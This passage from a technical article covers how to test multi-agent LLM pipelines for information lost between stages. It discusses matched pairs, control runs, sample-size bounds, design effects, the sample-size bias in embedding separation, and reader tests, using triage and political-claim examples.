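A small experiment in the paper tests the same point with language models. A planner that saw only the specialists' reports proposed assignments for eight service problems and got five right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the source records got all eight right, after opening an average of 2.25 records per problem. Eight problems are far too few to compare reviewers in general, but the researchers also listed every situation consistent with each set of reports and found that the planner and the first reviewer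 had always made the best choice the reports allowed. Their expected error rate was 45%, and all of it was *V*(*H*).

The same framework says when a planner may stop reading. Let *S*(*H*) be the set of all cases that could have produced what the planner has read, and *A*\*(*x*) the set of correct actions in case *x*. The planner can stop with a guaranteed correct answer exactly when

⋂ *A*\*(*x*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *x* in *S*(*H*).

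At least one action must be correct in every case that is still possible. An assessment that fits both Note A and Note B fails this test, so the decider should reopen the note.

The rule counts every possible case, however improbable. In medicine, a decider that followed it strictly could almost never stop, because most summaries are compatible with something dangerous. A working pipeline needs some tolerance for error, and the costs in the specification are the natural basis for setting it.

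### Matched pairs

A *matched pair* is two test cases that are identical except for one fact that should, or should not, change the decision. Note A and Note B are not a matched pair because they differ in onset, medicines, history of migraine and the nurse's instruction. If both patients end up at level 3, a tester can't tell which lost distinction was responsible. A better test would compare Note A with a copy in which the headache built up over a day, then with a copy in which "must" has become "may", and so on for each distinction in the specification.

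A test needs some pairs in which the assessment should change, to catch an evaluator that writes the same assessment for every patient, and some in which it should not, to catch one that reacts to every word. Aljohani and colleagues appended one phrase at a time to real triage notes and counted how often the triage level changed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed its answer after 16.0% of the social and contextual phrases, and a version that the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so after only 5.3%. The trained model might have been ignoring anything added to a note, so they also appended findings that should raise the urgency. When they added "actively seizing on arrival", the trained model raised the urgency for every patient, and the original model did so for 86%.

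Testers should compare the members of a pair with each other, as this study shows. It compared each version with a note that had no added phrase. Adding "commercially insured" changed the original model's answer for 19.9% of patients, and adding "uninsured" changed it for 19.6%. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding any line at all, though to a tester who looked only at the uninsured version, it would have looked like strong bias against people without insurance. The two phrases did differ in the direction of the changes, with the model moving 5.1% of patients up when they were uninsured and 1.4% when they had commercial cover. Only a direct comparison of the two versions would show how many patients' levels depend on insurance.

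Changing two things at once causes a similar problem. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped both the gender and the first name in 9,346 adult triage cases, leaving out 22 others, such as prostate complaints, for which the swap would make no medical sense. When the answers differed, two of the five models rated the female version less urgent more often than the male version, by a ratio of 2.15 to 1 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.34 to 1 for Gemini-3-Flash. When the researchers changed only the gender, the ratio fell to 1.57 for DeepSeek and to 1.00 for Gemini, whose imbalance appeared only when the name changed as well.

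Young and Matthews could use a program to swap words because every case followed a template. Changing the tone requires rewriting the case, and a model that does this may alter more than the tester asked for. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers checked 100 moral dilemmas that a model had altered. All 100 kept the central conflict, but only 94 passed every check. A 6% flaw rate is tolerable when the effect being measured is large, but it is too high for showing that a stage loses a distinction in fewer than 1% of cases, because the faulty pairs could easily outnumber the real losses.

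Gourabathina and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to rewrite their cases, dealt with this by asking physicians about the rewritten versions too. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so nobody could notice the change and deliberately answer consistently. The researchers then repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this figure isn't very informative because the researchers had selected the cases for the physicians' stability. They also point out that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that the two versions are clinically equivalent. A rewrite could describe a somewhat sicker patient without changing whether she needs an appointment.

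Finally, the source material has to contain the distinction. The template in *EQUITRIAGE* has fields for the complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, but not for how the symptoms developed over time. A tester could use it to build a pair of cases that differ in whether the patient takes warfarin. For a pair that differ in whether a headache peaked within a minute or built up over a day, the tester would have to write those notes or find fuller records.

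### What to record and which controls to run

For each case, Fernandez saved the original text, the collector's report, the evaluator's assessment and the final label. A tester needs all four to locate a loss, because someone who keeps only the label can tell that a pair has merged but not where. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs and to record the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different input length limits, or in a compressed form that behaves differently. Prompts are worth saving word for word because an error in the language of a prompt has changed one set of published results.

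The guide also recommends using separate cases for adjusting prompts and for measuring the final result. A developer who rewrites the evaluator's instructions until the evaluator mentions the warfarin in the test notes has learned little about whether it will mention other medicines.

Three control runs help to interpret what the full pipeline does.

| Run | What the decider reads | What a difference from the full pipeline suggests |
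|---|---|---|
| Passthrough control | The collector's report, forwarded unchanged by the evaluator's step | The evaluator's rewriting changed the decision |
| Run without the stage | The collector's report, presented as such | The stage as a whole changed the decision, including the authority that its name lends to a message |
| Decider sees the source | The original note | The earlier stages lost information or made it harder to use |

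The first two runs give the decider the same patient information in different prompts. In the passthrough control, the prompt still presents that information as an expert assessment. Liu and colleagues found that an announcement of approval could change what an executor did with a task, so this difference is worth testing. The run without the stage should also have the same total allowance for reasoning as the full pipeline, as in Tran and Kiela's comparison. Otherwise a tester could mistake the benefit of extra computation for the benefit of an extra agent.

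Giving the decider the note is a practical substitute for calculating *V*(*H*), because nobody can list every patient who might fit an assessment the way Ao and colleagues listed the possible cases in their service problems. If the decider places the patient in Note A at level 2 from the note and at level 3 from the assessment, the earlier stages probably caused the error. If it chooses level 3 both times, better handoffs won't help. The tester should try the note both alone and with the assessment, because a decider that has both may rely on the assessment.

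Sun and colleagues added a control for handoffs that weaken an instruction. They repaired the handoff and checked whether the next agent's behaviour recovered. If that agent sends the patient to a doctor once "must" is restored to the assessment, the missing word probably caused the earlier failure.

The tester also needs to repeat every run, because models can give different answers to the same input even at *temperature* zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Aljohani and colleagues ran ten models five times on 352 notes. Seven always gave the same answers. Another, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.7% of notes, and the researchers excluded it. Excluding an inconsistent model makes sense in a study of bias, but in a pipeline the inconsistency is itself a fault. If an evaluator mentions warfarin in only two runs out of five, the tester should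 report it.

*EQUITRIAGE* shows what can go wrong when a tester measures this variation in only one model. Young and Matthews ran 500 cases twice through Gemini-3-Flash and found that 0.4% of the answers changed, compared with 11.7% when they swapped gender and name. They did not repeat this check for the other four models. In one experiment, they removed the name, age and gender from every case, which should have made the two cases in each pair identical. Gemini's answers then differed in 0.5% of pairs, but DeepSeek's still differed in 11.9%, compared with 12.0% when the names and genders were present. Most of DeepSeek's changes therefore look like random variation. The tendency to give women the less urgent level is more likely to be a real effect, because random changes should go equally often in both directions and the imbalance disappeared when the identifying details were removed.

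### How many cases

Suppose the pipeline keeps a distinction in all 300 of the pairs that test it. If the true loss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no losses in 300 independent pairs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the loss rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit is the rate *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, no losses in 300 pairs would put the limit at about 1.5%.

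One loss in 300 pairs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and a tester would need roughly 475 pairs, still with only one loss, to bring it back to 1%. The pass threshold is a separate choice, but the tester should check in advance that there are enough cases to support it.

Standard formulas for a confidence interval are unreliable when a test finds no losses, because the usual standard error is then zero, which would imply that the pipeline never loses the distinction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for any test with fewer than a few hundred cases.

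The upper limit on the loss rate also depends on how many of the losses the checker detects. If it detects only half, finding none in 300 pairs supports an upper limit of 2% rather than 1%.

The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, and most test sets are too small within subgroups. If only ten of the 300 pairs involve level 1 patients, the sickest group, finding no losses among them is compatible with a loss rate of 26% for that group. In a hospital where 1% of patients belong at level 1, a tester would have to collect about 30,000 consecutive notes to get 300 level 1 cases. It is more sensible to *oversample*, which means deliberately including a larger share of severe cases than the hospital sees.

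Young and Matthews oversampled level 1 patients, who made up 16.8% of their test set but only 5.9% of the hospital records it came from. A tester who wants the overall rate for the hospital needs to reweight the results from such a set. Suppose a pipeline loses a distinction for 20% of level 1 patients and 2% of the others. The overall rate would be 5.0% in the test set but 3.1% in the hospital. Neither figure shows the 20% rate for level 1 patients, so the tester should also report each level separately.

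### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running 60 pairs five times each is not equivalent to testing 300 different pairs, because the five runs share the same note. If the evaluator can handle the phrase "full strength within a minute", it will probably do so every time, and the repeats don't test whether it can handle a note in which the nurse wrote "thunderclap" instead.

Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

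1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is how strongly the results for one case resemble each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases they are worth.

| Similarity between runs of one case (ρ) | Design effect | 60 pairs run five times are worth | Approximate upper limit if there are no losses |
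|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 cases | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 100 cases | 3% |
| 1 | 5 | 60 cases | 5% |

A tester who has seen no losses can't estimate ρ for losses, because the results don't vary. It is safest to count 60 pairs as 60 cases, however many times each pair is run.

Treating repeated runs of a case as separate cases makes results look more precise than they are. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals calculated from individual runs would have been about 1.5 times too narrow. It avoided this by resampling whole tasks, each with all five runs. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the correct standard errors were between 1.4 and 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on how closely the questions in a group were related.

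The same applies to variants of a case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers as one unit, which reduced one set of 195 prompts to 75 units. Aljohani and colleagues tried 39 phrases on 352 notes, which gave 13,728 comparisons for each model but from only 352 patients. A study by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, produced more than 1.7 million outputs from 1,000 emergency cases.

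Repeated runs show whether the pipeline always merges a pair or does so only occasionally, and the two faults may need different repairs. With a fixed budget, though, testing new patients is usually more informative than adding runs.

### When experts disagree

Every calculation so far depends on somebody knowing the correct action. In triage, that is doubtful for the headache patients. Young and Matthews note that the index's official handbook relies on a nurse's overall impression at several points, particularly in choosing between levels 2 and 3.

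Gourabathina and colleagues treated the majority view of three physicians as correct. A majority vote works well when physicians largely agree, but it can make a label look more certain than it is when they are divided. If 60% of all physicians would put a patient at level 2 and 40% at level 3, a panel of three has a 65% chance of voting for level 2. Two such panels would agree only 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each chose between the two levels at random. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the labels in a test are this uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

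Separating questions of fact from questions of judgment removes part of the difficulty. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking records of AI runs, advises that one careful person can label an objective feature, but a subjective one needs several raters. One person can therefore check whether the assessment mentions warfarin, but it takes several clinicians to judge whether warfarin should move this patient to level 2. If the clinicians disagree, the tester can still report that the pipeline lost the fact, but should not count the resulting level as an error. A pair belongs in the main test only if the clinicians agree on whether its two patients need the same action or different ones.

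Split cases are still worth keeping, because a good decider should recognise them. Han and colleagues allowed a third verdict, "uncertain", and wrote 257 cases in which all the facts were known but the policy did not cover the situation or contradicted itself. In another 1,362 cases they withheld a decisive fact, so that the model had to ask for it. Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases and agreed with the intended verdict in 28 of 30 complete cases, 29 of 30 with missing facts and all 30 uncertain ones. Because the experts reviewed the cases jointly, these figures do not show how often two experts working independently would agree with each other.

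GPT-5 reached the right verdict in 90.2% of cases but scored only 12.8 out of 100 for recognising uncertain ones, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 on the same measure. Uncertain cases made up just 5% of the test, so this difference could have little effect on overall accuracy.

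## Measuring separation between categories in embedding space

Matched pairs can test only the distinctions listed in the specification. Fernandez's measure, *inter-label separation*, needs no such list. The tester takes texts from cases with known labels and, without having to read them, checks whether texts with different labels move closer together in embedding space on their way to the decider. But the result also depends on the number of texts per label, and this effect accounts for most of the size of several published figures.

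### How the measure works

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. Fernandez used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small free model that gives each text 384 numbers and plays no part in the pipeline's decisions. According to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page, the model scales each embedding to a vector of length 1, so each text is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two texts is 0 if they are identical and about 1.41 if they have nothing in common.

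For each label *i*, the tester averages the embeddings of all texts with that label. The result, *c*ᵢ, is the label's *centroid*. Inter-label separation is

*S* = the mean of ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖ over all pairs of labels,

so five triage levels give five centroids and ten distances. *Compression* at a stage is the percentage by which *S* has fallen since the original texts:

100 × (*S*(input) − *S*(stage)) / *S*(input).

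### What Fernandez found

The main experiment used LIAR, a collection of 12,836 political claims with six ratings from "pants-fire" to "true". Fernandez took 100 claims for each of five ratings and left out "true", although the decider could still choose that rating.

| Text | Separation | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 0.1480 | |
| Collector's report | 0.1484 | −0.3% |
| Evaluator's assessment | 0.1328 | 10.3% |

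The collector also rewrites every claim, so rewriting does not always lower the separation score. To find out what lowers it, Fernandez tested five variants, including a passthrough control and a run without the evaluator. The original claims in this test had a separation of 0.1415.

| Evaluator's task | Separation | Change from the original claims |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the claim (the original evaluator) | 0.1180 | −16.6% |
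| Weigh the points for and against | 0.1015 | −28.3% |
| Give a score from 1 to 10 | 0.1110 | −21.6% |
| Look for signs that the claim is credible | 0.2052 | +45.0% |
| Forward the report unchanged | 0.1418 | +0.2% |
| None (evaluator removed) | No text to measure | |

The passthrough control behaved as expected. The evaluator that looked for signs of credibility raised the separation well above that of the original claims, but it also pushed the decider's answers strongly toward "mostly-true" and "true". No claim in the sample was rated "true", and only a fifth were rated "mostly-true". A tester who used separation to measure decision quality would have chosen this evaluator over all the others.

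Fernandez also wrote 20 sets of instructions, from a near-copy at level 0 to extreme criticism at level 19, and tried each on two samples with 10 claims per rating. Separation stayed near 0.43 up to level 5. It fell to its lowest value, about 0.31 (29.1% compression), at level 9, which asks for a balanced opinion. Under harsher instructions, compression varied irregularly between about 7% and 23%. Fernandez argues that abstraction matters more than severity, because a request for a balanced opinion produces the same general phrases whatever the claim.

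The last experiment used the same evaluator instructions for pipelines in three domains. The film reviews came from SST-5, which has five levels of sentiment, and the triage cases came from Triagegeist, a synthetic set of patients' complaints with urgency levels.

| Domain | Original texts | Assessments | Compression | Compression in the first version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims | 0.1480 | 0.1328 | 10.3% | 41.7% |
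| Film reviews | 0.2077 | 0.1491 | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| Triage | 0.4433 | 0.4029 | 9.1% | 20.0% |

In all three, the decider's answers clustered toward the middle of the scale. For example, it labeled 56% of the film reviews neutral. Fernandez suggests that triage loses proportionally less because its levels start so far apart.

The last column needs explaining because the first version of the paper contained a mismatch in the language of the prompts, and Fernandez replaced its results with new ones from English prompts. The headline figure fell from 41.7% to 10.3%. The first version also included a fitted formula that predicted compression from three features of the instructions. Fernandez left that analysis for later in the corrected version, which keeps only the preliminary observation that instructions with specific requirements seem to preserve more separation than a general request for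 critique.

Language cannot fully explain the difference between the two versions, however. The separation of the original claims fell from 0.4345 to 0.1480, even though no prompt alters those claims. But the sample grew from 10 to 100 claims per rating. In triage, where the sample stayed the same, the separation of the original texts was 0.4433 in both versions.

### Random error in the averages

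If someone splits 20 political claims at random into two groups of ten, the groups' average embeddings will still be some distance apart, because one group happens to contain more claims about taxes and the other more about immigration. With groups of 1,000, these chance differences nearly cancel out.

Let *D* be the true distance between two labels, which is the distance between their averages over an unlimited supply of texts. Let *v* be the within-label variance, the mean squared distance of a text from its own label's true average. An average of *n* texts misses the true average by a random error, whose squared length is *v*/*n* on average. The errors for two labels are independent, so they add up:

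E[‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖²] = *D*² + 2*v*/*n*.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) derives the equivalent formula for repeated measurements.

The calculations from here on are not Fernandez's. They apply the formula to the published figures, so we first need the sample size behind each figure. The last column of this table is *nS*²/2, the variance *v* at which random error alone would produce the whole separation. Because every embedding has length 1, *v* cannot exceed 1.

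| Texts | Texts per label | Separation | *v* if the labels did not differ at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, stage test | 100 | 0.1480 | 1.10 |
| Claims, test of evaluator variants | 100 | 0.1415 | 1.00 |
| Near-copies of claims, levels 0–5 | 10 | About 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Claims, first version | 10 | 0.4345 | 0.94 |
| Triage cases | 10 | 0.4433 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews, as described | 10 | 0.2077 | 0.22 |
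| Film reviews, if there were 50 per label | 50 | 0.2077 | 1.08 |

The paper describes a sample of 50 film reviews, 10 per label. With 10 per label, the variance could be no more than about 0.22, and reviews of quite different films would have to be nearly alike. About 50 reviews per label would fit much better, but we can't tell which number is right without the data.

If random error were all there was, ten times as many claims would divide the separation by √10, or 3.16. The actual ratio, 0.43 to 0.1415, is 3.04. Two sample sizes give two equations,

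0.43² = *D*² + 0.2*v*
0.1415² = *D*² + 0.02*v*,

and solving them gives *v* ≈ 0.92 and *D* ≈ 0.04. Random error would then make up about 99% of the squared separation at 10 claims per rating and about 91% at 100.

The estimate of *D* is rough because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Rounding in the figure 0.43 alone could put *D* anywhere between 0.035 and 0.047, and calculating it from the other two figures for claims, 0.4345 and 0.1480, gives 0.06. The calculation also assumes that every rating has the same variance, that the near-copies vary as much as the original claims, and that the square of the mean distance is close to the mean squared distance. The estimate of *v* stays close to 0.9 despite these uncertainties.

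The first version of the paper also reports *cosine similarities* for the assessments, which allow an independent check. Cosine similarity is 1 when two texts coincide and 0 when they have nothing in common. For vectors of length 1, the mean similarity between texts with the same label is 1 − *v*. Fernandez gives it as 0.61 to 0.68, so *v* was between 0.32 and 0.39. With 10 texts per rating and no true difference between ratings, random error would produce a separation of 0.25 to 0.28, a range that includes the published figure of 0.2534.

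The same paragraph reports similarities of 0.93 to 0.96 *between* ratings and concludes that assessments with different ratings had become more alike than assessments with the same rating. Individual texts from two groups cannot, on average, be that much more similar across the groups than within them, so the higher figures must be similarities between centroids. Averaging removes most of what makes individual texts differ. The formula predicts similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 between centroids of ten texts when the texts do not differ systematically by rating.

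### Reading the published results again

Random error can produce apparent compression when nothing has been lost, and it can also hide a real loss. The next table starts from invented but realistic values, *D* = 0.06 and *v* = 0.92. With 100 texts per label, these values reproduce the separation of 0.148 that Fernandez measured for the original claims.

| What the evaluator does | Compression with 10 texts per label | With 100 | With 1,000 |
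|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the true distance | 0.7% | 6.3% | 29.0% |
| Removes the true distance completely | 1.0% | 8.5% | 41.8% |
| Leaves the true distance alone but lowers *v* to 0.70 | 12.5% | 10.6% | 4.1% |

With 10 texts per label, an evaluator that made the labels' averages identical would show 1% compression, while a harmless one that only wrote more uniform assessments would show 12.5%. Percentages from different sample sizes are therefore hardly comparable.

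The table also shows that the published result could occur without the evaluator reducing the true distance between categories. Suppose the claims have the estimated true distance of 0.04 and the evaluator leaves it unchanged, but the variance falls from 0.92 to 0.80 because the assessments share stock phrases. The measured separation then falls from 0.142 to 0.133, almost exactly the 0.1328 that Fernandez reports for assessments. The claims in that test started a little higher, at 0.1480. Whether lower variance alone explains the drop from there depends on the variance of the assessments, which the paper does not give.

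| Variance of the assessments | True distance that would give 0.1328 | Compared with 0.06 for the original claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | Almost 0 | The ratings have merged |
| 0.70 | 0.06 | No change |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | The ratings have moved apart |

Some conclusions don't need the missing variance. The critical, balanced and scoring evaluators produced separations of 0.1180, 0.1015 and 0.1110. If their assessments had varied as much as the original claims, random error alone would have produced a separation of 0.136. The assessments must therefore have become more alike *within* each rating, with a variance of at most about 0.70, 0.52 and 0.62. The results across the 20 levels of instructions support the same conclusion. With 10 claims per rating, the true distance contributes no more than about 2% of the squared separation, so losing it could not explain a fall of 29.1%. Nearly all of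 that fall must come from assessments becoming more uniform. This agrees with Fernandez's account of shared phrasing, but uniform phrasing does not by itself merge the ratings.

The rise to 0.2052 under the credibility-seeking evaluator, however, is too large for random error to explain. Because *v* cannot exceed 1, error can account for at most 0.02 of the squared separation of 0.042, which leaves a true distance of at least 0.15. This increase is the paper's strongest evidence that an evaluator changed the distance between ratings.

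For triage, the starting separation of 0.4433 is about what 10 claims per rating give, so it is not evidence that triage levels lie unusually far apart. The 9.1% compression could reflect a real loss, more uniform writing, or both. But both versions of the paper used the same triage texts, so the change from 20.0% to 9.1% probably reflects the corrected prompts.

Telling these possibilities apart would require the raw embeddings, or at least the mean similarity between texts with the same label at every stage. The embeddings would also show how much the critical evaluator's 10.3% compression varies by chance. Its compression was 16.6% in another test, which suggests the variation is not small.

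None of this shows that the evaluator is harmless. The decider's answers cluster toward the middle, which is separate evidence of a problem, although a cautious decider could produce the same pattern even from a perfect assessment.

### Correcting the measure

The simplest correction is to estimate 2*v*/*n* and subtract it. With embeddings of length 1, a tester can do this without estimating *v* separately:

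*D*² ≈ *w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ − 2*b*ᵢⱼ.

Here *w*ᵢ is the mean cosine similarity between different texts with label *i*, and *b*ᵢⱼ is the mean similarity between texts with label *i* and texts with label *j*. The random error disappears because no text is compared with itself. If the mean similarity is 0.0800 between texts with the same label and 0.0782 between texts with different labels, the squared distance is 0.0036 and the distance is 0.06. A difference this small is hard to detect with the uncorrected measure.

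*Cross-validation* reaches the same target by splitting the texts. The tester divides each label's texts at random into halves A and B, computes the centroids *x* and *y* of two labels in each half, and multiplies the two differences:

(*x*_A − *y*_A) · (*x*_B − *y*_B).

A true difference appears in both halves, so it remains when they are multiplied. Random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so their product averages zero. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that this method loses some precision. When the true distance is zero, the estimate from two halves has twice the variance of the uncorrected one, but with ten parts the variance would be only 11% higher. Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, recommend either a refined version of cross-validation or subtracting the distances within each group. Subtraction was usually slightly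 more accurate in their simulations. They used brain recordings and simulated signals, but the algebra is the same for text. Paraphrases or repeated runs of the same case must stay in the same half, or the halves will share errors.

A corrected squared distance can be negative. The tester should report negative values unchanged, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) warns that noise makes it difficult to compare distances, especially as ratios. Compression is a ratio, and even after correction, dividing by an original distance barely above zero can produce almost any percentage. It is safer to report the corrected distance at each stage with an interval.

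*Label permutation* shows what random error alone would produce. The tester shuffles the labels among the texts, computes the separation again, and repeats this many times. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use the *p*-value

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

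If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, *p* is 1.3%. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) used shuffling to re-examine the well-known claim that neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow. The usual similarity scores rise with the size of the embeddings even when the embeddings are unrelated. After calibration by shuffling, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

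Shuffling the labels tests whether the categories differ at one stage, but not whether the difference has shrunk between stages. A significant difference in the original texts and a non-significant one in the assessments don't prove a loss, because the second result may have narrowly missed significance. A direct test is to compute the corrected distances at both stages for the same cases and measure the change. Repeating this on random halves of the cases shows how stable the change is.

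Rauba and colleagues designed their test to determine whether changing a model's input changes its outputs, a question closer to matched pairs. A tester could have the evaluator produce 20 assessments of Note A and 20 of a copy in which the headache built up over a day. The test compares similarities within the first set of assessments with similarities between the two sets, then shuffles the assessments between the sets and repeats the comparison. It shuffles the texts rather than the similarity scores because scores that involve the same text are not independent. A non-significant result means only that the test detected no difference using this embedding model.

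Equal sample sizes also matter. In triage, level 1 patients are rare, so a tester might have 10 texts for level 1 and 100 for every other level. With a variance of 0.92 and no true differences, level 1 would appear to be 0.32 from each of the other levels, while those levels would appear to be only 0.14 from one another. Level 1 would look like the best-preserved level only because it had the fewest texts. Sample sizes must also match across stages, so if the evaluator produces no assessment for some cases, the tester should drop those cases from the original texts too.

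Finally, two categories can have the same centroid even when their embeddings are distributed differently. If level 2 assessments fell into two clusters, one for chest pain and one for severe headache, and level 3 assessments lay midway between them, the two centroids would be the same. *CondRelBench* (2026) addresses this with *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares whole collections of embeddings. It adds the mean similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the mean similarity between them. If similarity is the ordinary product of two vectors, the result is the squared distance between centroids. With other definitions of similarity, the result can also reflect differences in spread and shape. *CondRelBench* used the test to compare texts from PubMed, texts from Reddit and synthetic texts, and it distinguished all three pairs after correction for multiple tests. Maximum mean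 discrepancy also needs shuffled labels for comparison, because its standard formula includes each text's similarity to itself.

### Length and style

Even after correction for random error, the measure can reflect style, length and shared vocabulary as well as meaning. Fernandez acknowledges that the study did not separately control for these. If an evaluator added the same paragraph about the limits of the evidence to every assessment, all the embeddings would move toward a common point and even the corrected distances would shrink, although the assessments would still contain every fact about every claim.

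One remedy is to report *D*²/*v* as well as *D*. If every embedding moves 20% of the way toward a common point, the true distance falls by 20%, so its square and the variance both fall by 36% and the ratio stays the same. A more direct control is to have a model rewrite each original text in the evaluator's format, with the same headings and length but no judgment, and compare the result with the real assessment. Any compression that appears in both comes from the format.

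Length can also determine how much of a text the embedding model processes. The model that Fernandez used cuts off any text after 256 word pieces, according to Hugging Face. That is roughly 200 English words. If an evaluator discussed the evidence for 250 words and ended with "a doctor must see her before she goes to the waiting room", the embedding would leave out its most important sentence. Cutting every text to the same length makes the comparison fair but does not restore that sentence. For long assessments, the tester should embed each part separately or use a model that accepts longer input.

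### What embeddings miss

Even when a text fits within the limit, a single word has little influence on its embedding. Wolfram's *MiniLM V2 Text Feature Extractor* page explains that the embedding is an average over all the word pieces in the text. Changing "must" to "may" in a 150-word assessment therefore changes the embedding very little, even though it turns a requirement into a permission.

This weakness affects some agent systems already in use, which accept a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original is high enough. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none. The check rejects only rewrites that score below 0.60, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

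The check did worst on edits that weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should", and on edits that changed a quantity. Frias measured how often a faithful rewrite scored as more similar to the original than a damaging edit did, where guessing would give 50%. In two sets of examples, the figures were 0% and 12.5% for weakened obligations, and 16% and 7% for changed quantities. Negations were close to guessing, at 43% and 44%. The figures are low because a faithful paraphrase replaces many words, whereas a dangerous edit often replaces one.

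*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) also reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple example in which a sentence should score closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differed only in that one had "may" where the other had "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

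Some models do better than others, though. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared about as many words with the original. The two best of nine configurations ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time on these pairs. The sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that the models' apparent failure to detect reversals comes partly from comparing lightly edited reversals with heavily edited paraphrases. Before relying on an embedding model, a tester can check it the same way, using faithful and damaging rewrites of triage notes that change about the same number of words.

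Embedding models can also fail to distinguish numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average across different number formats, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The MiniLM model that Fernandez used scored 50.6% on the basic version. Deng and colleagues point out that "blood pressure is 120/80" and "blood pressure is 180/110" are nearly identical sentences that report very different findings. This casts doubt on the low separation measured for the evaluator that scored each claim from 1 to 10, because a decider can easily tell a 3 from an 8 but this embedding model may hardly distinguish them.

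Separation can therefore be low even when the text, and sometimes the embedding itself, still contains the distinction. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven embedding models, including the same MiniLM, on positive and negative film reviews. In one collection, a simple classifier trained on MiniLM's embeddings identified the sentiment of 77.4% of reviews correctly. Yet the mean similarity between reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.015 higher than between reviews with opposite sentiments, which corresponds to a true distance of about 0.17. In a second collection, the distance was about 0.13. Most of the variation in the embeddings reflects other things, such as what the film is about, so differences in sentiment barely affect the overall distance.

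Larger models did not close the gap. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with roughly 180 times as many parameters as MiniLM, identified sentiment correctly 91.3% of the time, but its difference in similarity was still only 0.029. A stronger embedding model than MiniLM would make negations and numbers easier to detect in some cases, but the distance between centroids would still not measure what a reader can learn from the text.

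## Testing whether the next agent can recover and use the information

A *reader test* is the most direct way to find out what a reader can learn from a message. A fixed model or classifier receives only one stage's output and tries to recover a fact about the case or its correct label. An embedding distance summarises a whole collection of texts in one number, whereas a reader test can show which facts are lost, for example that an evaluator keeps the patients' ages but omits their medicines.

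### How to run a reader test

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used such a test to study messages that pass through several agents. The same steps work for triage:

1. Before any agent reads the cases, turn each distinction in the specification into a question with a short answer, such as "Did the headache reach full strength within a minute?" or "Must a doctor see the patient before she goes to the waiting room?" Take the true answers from the original notes.
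2. Choose a reader and keep its model, prompt and settings the same throughout. It sees one message at a time, without the true answers, and it may answer "unknown".
3. Have a program compare its answers with the true ones. Zeng's program required numbers to match completely, so it did not accept "170" for "17".
4. Repeat the test at every stage, starting with the original note.

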